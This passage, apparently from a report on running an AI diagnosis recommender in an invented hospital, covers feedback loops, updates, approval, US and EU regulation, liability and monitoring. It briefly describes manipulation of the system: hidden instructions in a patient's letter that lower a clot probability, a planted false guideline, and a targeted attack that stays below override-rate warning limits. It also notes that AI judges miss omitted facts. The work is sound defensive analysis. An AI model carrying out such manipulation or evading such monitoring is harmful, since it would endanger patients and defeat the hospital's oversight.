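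Hiding the recommender's list can harm many patients. Suppose the invented hospital hides it for 10 of its 200 patients each day, and the recommender raises the share of correct diagnoses in live care by 12 percentage points, as it did in the hospital's test. Then 438 more patients would get a wrong diagnosis over a year, or 36 over 30 days. Hiding the list is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the suggestions help, and for a limited time. The rule that keeps pulmonary embolism on the screen for high-risk patients should stay on for everyone, including those whose list is hidden.

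Doctors may also learn from the suggestions they see and apply the lesson to patients in the withheld group. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* looked for this in a trial of alerts about drugs that could worsen kidney injury. The alerts' effect did not shrink significantly as hospitals used them for longer or as clinicians saw more of them. That is encouraging, though clinicians may still have learned a little from the alerts. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals instead of patients, but warn that such trials are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date when they end.

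Modelling outcomes under each treatment gives several predictions instead of one, such as the risk of septic shock with early fluids and without them. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded condition. Doctors give early fluids to 80 of them, of whom 8 develop shock. Of the 20 who don't get early fluids, 8 develop shock. A model that ignores treatment would estimate the risk at 16% for every patient, but it is 10% with early fluids and 40% without them.

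Patients are rarely so alike, so statisticians use methods such as inverse probability weighting, which weights each patient by one divided by the probability of receiving the treatment they received. Here, one patient in five went untreated, so each untreated patient counts for five, and the 8 events become 40 in 100. This works only if the record contains everything that affected the doctors' choices. If the doctors left 20 patients untreated because those patients looked well, the other patients' risk without treatment would be higher than 40%. Adam and colleagues mention a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The usual explanation is that the model didn't account for hospitals treating patients with asthma more intensively.

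The method also needs records of some patients who received each treatment. It could not estimate the benefit of ECMO for transplant patients if none of them had received it, so doctors would need evidence from another hospital or a trial.

Not retraining a model keeps it from learning from contaminated labels, but the model becomes outdated. In the study of children's emergency admissions described earlier, the average error of a model without retraining almost quadrupled in five years. Freezing the model also doesn't stop its suggestions from changing care. Doctors would still withhold ECMO from patients with a predicted survival of 9%, and the warnings about septic shock would still look false.

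For the invented hospital, the most practical choice is to mark every record from the first day, confirm a random sample of diagnoses, and retrain on the older records plus the confirmed new ones. It can also use Adam and colleagues' proposed test, which compares the model's sensitivity on records from before and after deployment. A jump from 90% to 100%, as in the first example, would be a reason to suspect contaminated labels, although better diagnosis could also raise sensitivity. The hospital needs statistical modelling mainly for predictions that lead to treatment. It needs to withhold suggestions at random if the confirmed sample leaves serious doubt about whether they help.

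### When a more accurate version leads to more mistakes

A new version can cause harm even if it is trained on perfect labels, because doctors learn where the old one tends to fail. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers usually judge an update by its overall performance, although it can introduce new errors that affect users. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, cites research in which an update that made a model more accurate could still make the people working with it less accurate.

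Suppose the old recommender is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and 12 of these errors involve patients who recently had surgery. Doctors have noticed this, so they correct 75% of its errors in such patients but only 25% in other patients. The new version is wrong in 16 cases, none of them after surgery. We assume for simplicity that doctors accept every correct suggestion.

| Invented version | Errors after surgery | Errors elsewhere | Errors that doctors correct | Team accuracy |
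|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 12 | 8 | 11 | 91% |
| New | 0 | 16 | 4 | 88% |

The recommender's accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but the team's falls from 91% to 88% because doctors still trust the recommender on the kinds of cases where the new version makes all its mistakes, and check it carefully only on the others. Their habits may adapt in time, but they might never catch up if the hospital installs a new version every three months.

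When staff rerun the hospital's fixed test cases on a new version, they should therefore list every case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If these cases have something in common, such as patients under 40 with chest pain, the developers can try to fix the problem or tell doctors about it before the new version goes live. A short practice session on those cases would probably help doctors more than a notice that accuracy has risen by four points.

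The hospital can also update the system less often. Adam and colleagues found in 2022 that the number of updates made little difference to the spread of false labels if developers kept all the old data. In that case, the hospital can choose the interval by weighing how quickly the old version becomes outdated against how long doctors need to learn the new one's weaknesses.

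## Approving the system, monitoring it and withdrawing it

A more accurate version of a recommender can still cause doctors to make more mistakes, so a hospital shouldn't approve one on accuracy alone. Someone has to decide beforehand which test results are good enough, sign off on them, and have the authority to switch the system off later.

### What to require before use and who signs

Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) propose in *High Time for Pathology AI* that laboratories adopt software in stages: establishing a clinical need, choosing a tool, validating it locally, running a pilot, deploying it with safeguards and then monitoring it. They describe this framework as pragmatic and not formally validated, but its stages also suit a diagnosis recommender. A silent trial shows whether the software works on the hospital's current patients, and a pilot then shows what doctors do with its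 suggestions.

Buyers should check what a supplier's figures measure. In one study that Yousef and colleagues cite, three pathologists spent 58 seconds on each slide with AI and 129 seconds without it. This doesn't show that patients got their reports sooner, because reading the slide is only part of producing a report.

| Evidence required before use | Who signs at the invented hospital |
|---|---|
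| Written purpose, intended patients and users, legal status | Medical director |
| Local calibration and a count of omitted diseases | Head of the emergency department, with a statistician |
| Tests with altered records and documents | Head of information security |
| Doctors' wrong acceptances and wrong rejections | Head of the emergency department |
| Contract terms on model changes, sponsors' payments and responsibility for faults | Hospital's lawyer |
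| Plan for switching the system off and working without it | Chief nurse and a senior emergency doctor |

Each person who signs should have no stake in the purchase and should know the subject, unlike the officer who approved Practice Fusion's opioid option.

The hospital should write down its pass marks before testing begins. Otherwise, if it has already paid for the system, it may be tempted to accept whatever result the system achieves. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence required should grow with the possible harm, the number of patients reached and the difficulty of reversing the change. It also recommends comparing a new version with the one it replaces on sealed cases that played no part in development. Once developers use the results to revise the product, those cases are no longer an independent test.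 The article is about AI models that grade another model's output, known as AI judges, but the same precautions apply to a recommender.

### When US law treats the software as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support software from that definition in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The FDA still lists it as final guidance, although it isn't legally binding. Software is excluded only if it meets all four criteria.

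| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse images, signals or patterns | A single blood pressure reading, a radiologist's written report | A CT scan, an ECG waveform, hourly oxygen readings |
| Uses medical information | Symptoms, laboratory results, guidelines | Data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| Supports a health professional's decision | A ranked list of diagnoses or treatments | An alarm for sepsis, advice to patients |
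| Lets the professional independently review the basis | Sources and inputs that the doctor has time to check | Advice for an urgent decision |

The invented recommender uses notes and single measurements and displays a ranked list, so it may meet the first three criteria. It probably fails the fourth, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation when they are making a critical, time-sensitive decision. A possible clot in an emergency department calls for such a decision, so the system is probably a device there, although the same software might not be one in a clinic for long-standing coughs.

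Software that gives only one recommendation normally fails the third criterion. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". One of the FDA's examples is a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A supplier could hardly rely on this policy to show only pulmonary embolism, at 40%, when pneumonia is at 35%.

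For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state who the intended users and patients are, what data it needs and, in plain language, how its method works. The doctor should also be able to see what data the developers used, how the system performed in validation, and which of the patient's own data are missing or unexpected. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but it is still a device because doctors can't see which inputs it used or which most influenced its advice.

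These criteria deal with what a doctor can review, but the trials with planted errors showed that doctors can still miss errors they could have found. If a recommender falls outside the definition, the FDA does not review it as a device, so the hospital's own tests matter even more.

### Security rules and changes agreed in advance

Since 2023, US law has set security requirements for new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, provide updates and patches, and list the software components in the product. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the list helps a hospital check whether its recommender uses that component. But the list would not reveal a false guideline in the document library or a sponsor's influence on the menu.

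The FDA can also approve certain model changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a plan might allow retraining on newer records if sensitivity for pulmonary embolism stays above 90%, but not adding a new disease. The hospital should ask for the plan's limits and still run its own tests, because an authorised change can disrupt its doctors' habits.

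Such plans work less well when the manufacturer builds its product on another company's language model, which that company may change at any time. The FDA raises this problem in a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such changes, for instance through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models for manufacturers to cite. Manufacturers would still have to evaluate the finished product.

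*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a framework for judging risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In the invented hospital, a list of diagnoses would probably rank lower on the first axis than a suggestion to start an anticoagulant, though an error in either could have severe consequences.

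The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A product would first take standard tests of its knowledge and safety, then show how it performs with real patients' data, in a silent trial or under clinicians' review. After release, manufacturers might repeat the tests and have clinicians check samples of its output. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that it has proposed this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. For a recommender, it would be a poor trade unless the monitoring can detect attacks on small groups of patients, which is difficult.

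None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not even draft guidance, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 October 2026. According to Covington, formal policy could take months or years.

### The European dates

In the European Union, a diagnosis recommender usually has to comply with both medical device law and the AI Act of 2024. The Act treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before sale, and software that informs diagnosis generally needs such an assessment.

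The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The duties for these products were due to apply from 2 August 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. They will now apply from 2 August 2028, and those for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

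Several of these duties address problems hospitals already have. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires developers to protect high-risk systems against data poisoning and adversarial examples, and to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias. A hospital must assign oversight to trained staff and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

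The rules may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Recommenders remain regulated under device law during the delay.

### Liability for accepting and for rejecting a suggestion

A doctor can be sued for following a wrong suggestion or for rejecting a right one. Either way, a court would generally ask whether a competent doctor could reasonably have made the same decision. British courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision. The software's advice is evidence on that question but does not settle it.

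Suppose the invented recommender ranks pneumonia first and the doctor sends home a patient who has a clot. The patient's lawyer will ask why the doctor ignored the recent operation. If the recommender had ranked the clot first and the doctor had rejected it, the lawyer would have an easier case to argue, because the hospital's log would show that the correct diagnosis was on the doctor's screen.

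Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, report that clinicians worry about having to justify disagreeing with the software. In simulated consultations with actors as patients, British hospital clinicians decided whether to recommend insulin or a caesarean section. They generally preferred software that showed relevant risks without recommending a treatment. They also expected to be held liable whatever the software advised. One asked, "Am I going to put my GMC registration on the line", referring to the licence to practise. Lawton and colleagues agree that clinicians would have to justify rejecting the software's advice.

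They warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing blame as a heat sink absorbs heat. A clinician who makes the final decision appears to be in control, but may be unable to detect a fault in the training data or the design. If a hidden instruction in a letter lowers the displayed probability of a clot and the doctor skips the scan, the doctor would be held responsible because they had formal control, even though only the supplier or the security staff could have found the manipulation.

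The counterargument is that the doctor, unlike the software, can examine the patient. One clinician in the study objected that the system had ignored a patient's trauma from a previous birth, which mattered to the choice of delivery method. Patients also need someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. Lawton and colleagues accept this, and want clinicians to share liability with those who design, produce and deploy the system.

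The doctor should answer for overlooking the operation in the notes, the hospital for leaving the document library open, and the supplier for a defective update. This division is the fairest because it gives each party a reason to prevent the faults it can control. Current law may not divide liability this way. Lawton and colleagues consider British product liability law inadequate for AI. That law is based on a European directive of 1985. The EU's revised directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it does not apply in Britain.

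Until the law changes, Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to use only systems that give information without recommendations. That would relieve some of the pressure on doctors, but showing a 40% chance of a clot is already close to recommending that the doctor look for one. Removing the suggested scan could also increase omissions. The study recorded clinicians' views in simulations and did not measure whether patients would be safer. The invented hospital could keep the suggestions and have the contract state who pays for faults that doctors can't see. Its log of what each doctor saw would help to show whether the doctor could have seen the fault.

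### What an override rate can detect

Many AI devices sold in the United States were evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, according to Medical Device Network. Hospitals therefore need to check whether the devices continue to perform well. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) note in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that maintenance has long relied on users' complaints. They recommend designing models to stay stable, preparing for planned changes such as new laboratory codes, and monitoring performance automatically, with complaints kept as a last resort.

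The override rate is easy to monitor. Suppose the invented hospital first uses its recommender only for patients who are short of breath or have chest pain, which gives 500 leading diagnoses a week. Doctors normally accept 88% of them, as in the earlier example, and override 12%. The rate varies by chance, and its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or about 1.45 percentage points. Staff set warning limits three standard errors either side of the normal rate:

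12% ± 3 × 1.45% = about 7.6% to 16.4%

The table shows how two attacks would affect the rate if doctors keep accepting 95% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones.

| Invented situation | Overrides per 500 | Override rate | Outside the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week, model 80% accurate | 60 | 12% | No |
| Attack cuts accuracy to 50% | About 112 | 22.5% | Yes |
| Attack makes every suggestion wrong for a targeted 5% of patients | 67 | 13.4% | No |

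In the targeted attack, the 25 patients might be those who recently had surgery. Each week, doctors override 10 of the false suggestions and accept 15. The seven additional overrides are well within normal variation, so the chart has only about a 3% chance of giving a warning in any week. Pooling twelve weeks of data would narrow the limits to about 10.7% and 13.3%. The override rate would then just exceed the upper limit, but doctors would already have accepted 180 false diagnoses.

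The calculation assumes that cases are independent, but a single sceptical doctor who works five shifts in one week can raise the rate. If such effects double the variance, the limits widen to about 5.8% and 18.2%. Setting the limits from several months of the hospital's own weekly rates is safer, but they are valid only if the system was sound during those months. Practice Fusion's alert was corrupt from its first day, so a chart based on doctors' responses to it would have included the manipulation in its baseline.

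A rate below 7.6% deserves attention too. It could mean that the model has improved, or that doctors have stopped reading the suggestions.

Checking subgroups makes a targeted attack easier to find. Among the 25 patients with recent surgery, the normal number of overrides is three a week and the upper limit is between seven and eight. The attack raises the expected number to ten, and the count would exceed the limit in about 85% of weeks. But if staff follow 20 groups of this size, they will get a false alarm roughly every seven weeks. They also have to guess which group an attacker would choose. And if the false diagnoses are convincing enough for doctors to accept the usual 88% of them, override rates will not change on any chart.

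The hospital therefore also needs planted test cases. Every day, software can send records of invented patients with known diagnoses through the same version of the recommender that doctors use, without showing the results to anyone treating real patients. If an attack affects 5% of cases at random, 60 varied test cases have a 95% chance of including at least one that it changes. If it affects only patients with recent surgery, the set must include such patients. Staff should keep the cases secret, as with the earlier tests, and these cases must also look like real records. They won't reveal a tampered letter in one real patient's record.

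The random sample of diagnoses that staff confirm for retraining can serve as a further check. Having a language model confirm them instead would be cheaper, but Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight AI judge designs that could barely tell a complete clinical note from one with a fact removed. The judges were good at detecting added or altered content.

### What to do if someone may have manipulated the system

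The invented hospital's plan has seven steps, and staff start them in this order:

1. Switch off the suggestions. The senior doctor on duty can do this without waiting for proof. The screen stops showing the list, but the servers keep running, because shutting them down could destroy evidence. If an intruder may still have access, security staff disconnect the servers from the network.
2. Preserve the logs. Staff make read-only copies of the access records, the model file, its standing instructions, the documents it used and what each doctor saw.
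3. Find the exposed patients. The search goes back to the last date when staff know the system was sound, which may be long before the first alarm. If the targeted attack lasted six weeks, it reached 150 patients.
4. Review their care. Doctors who haven't seen the suggestions start with patients sent home without a test for a dangerous disease, and call them back if necessary. They also correct false diagnoses in the records, so that developers don't later train the model on them.
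5. Restore a known version. It must predate the manipulation, and so must its documents and search index.
6. Report the incident to the supplier, the authorities and the patients affected. US hospitals have ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. They may therefore have to report before they finish the earlier steps.
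7. Retest. Staff repeat the original approval tests and add the attack that succeeded. The people who approved the system sign again before doctors see any suggestions.

Switching everything off also harms patients. The recommender raises the share of correct diagnoses from 70% to 82% in the hospital's test, so without it about 60 fewer of the 500 patients each week would be diagnosed correctly. The targeted attack reduces that number by only 15 or 16. If staff knew exactly whom the attack affected, they could hide the list for those patients and leave it on for the rest. But they rarely know this on the first day, and the attacker may be able to change other suggestions. A missed clot can also do far more harm than an average error. It therefore makes sense to switch the whole system off first and restore it in stages as staff establish which parts are sound.

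### Working without the system

The hospital must be able to treat patients safely while the recommender is off, whether because of an attack, a power failure or the supplier's bankruptcy. Doctors need current guidelines and a simple clot-risk score, available on paper or on a separate computer. The rule that flags pulmonary embolism in high-risk patients should run in separate software, so that it keeps working when the model is switched off.

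Doctors also need to keep their diagnostic skills. If their unaided accuracy fell to 64%, as in the earlier example, they would make 90 fewer correct diagnoses in a week without the recommender, instead of 60 fewer. Regular practice on past cases without suggestions could slow the loss of skill without putting patients at risk. The department should rehearse a shutdown at least once a year, including at night, and arrange extra staff for long shutdowns.

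The hospital could decide in advance to withdraw the system permanently if doctors perform no better with it than without it, if the supplier will not disclose model changes, or if staff cannot find the cause of a serious incident. After withdrawal, the hospital should cut the supplier's access to patient data but keep the last version of the system and its logs, because a patient may bring a claim years later and the hospital will need to show what the doctor saw.
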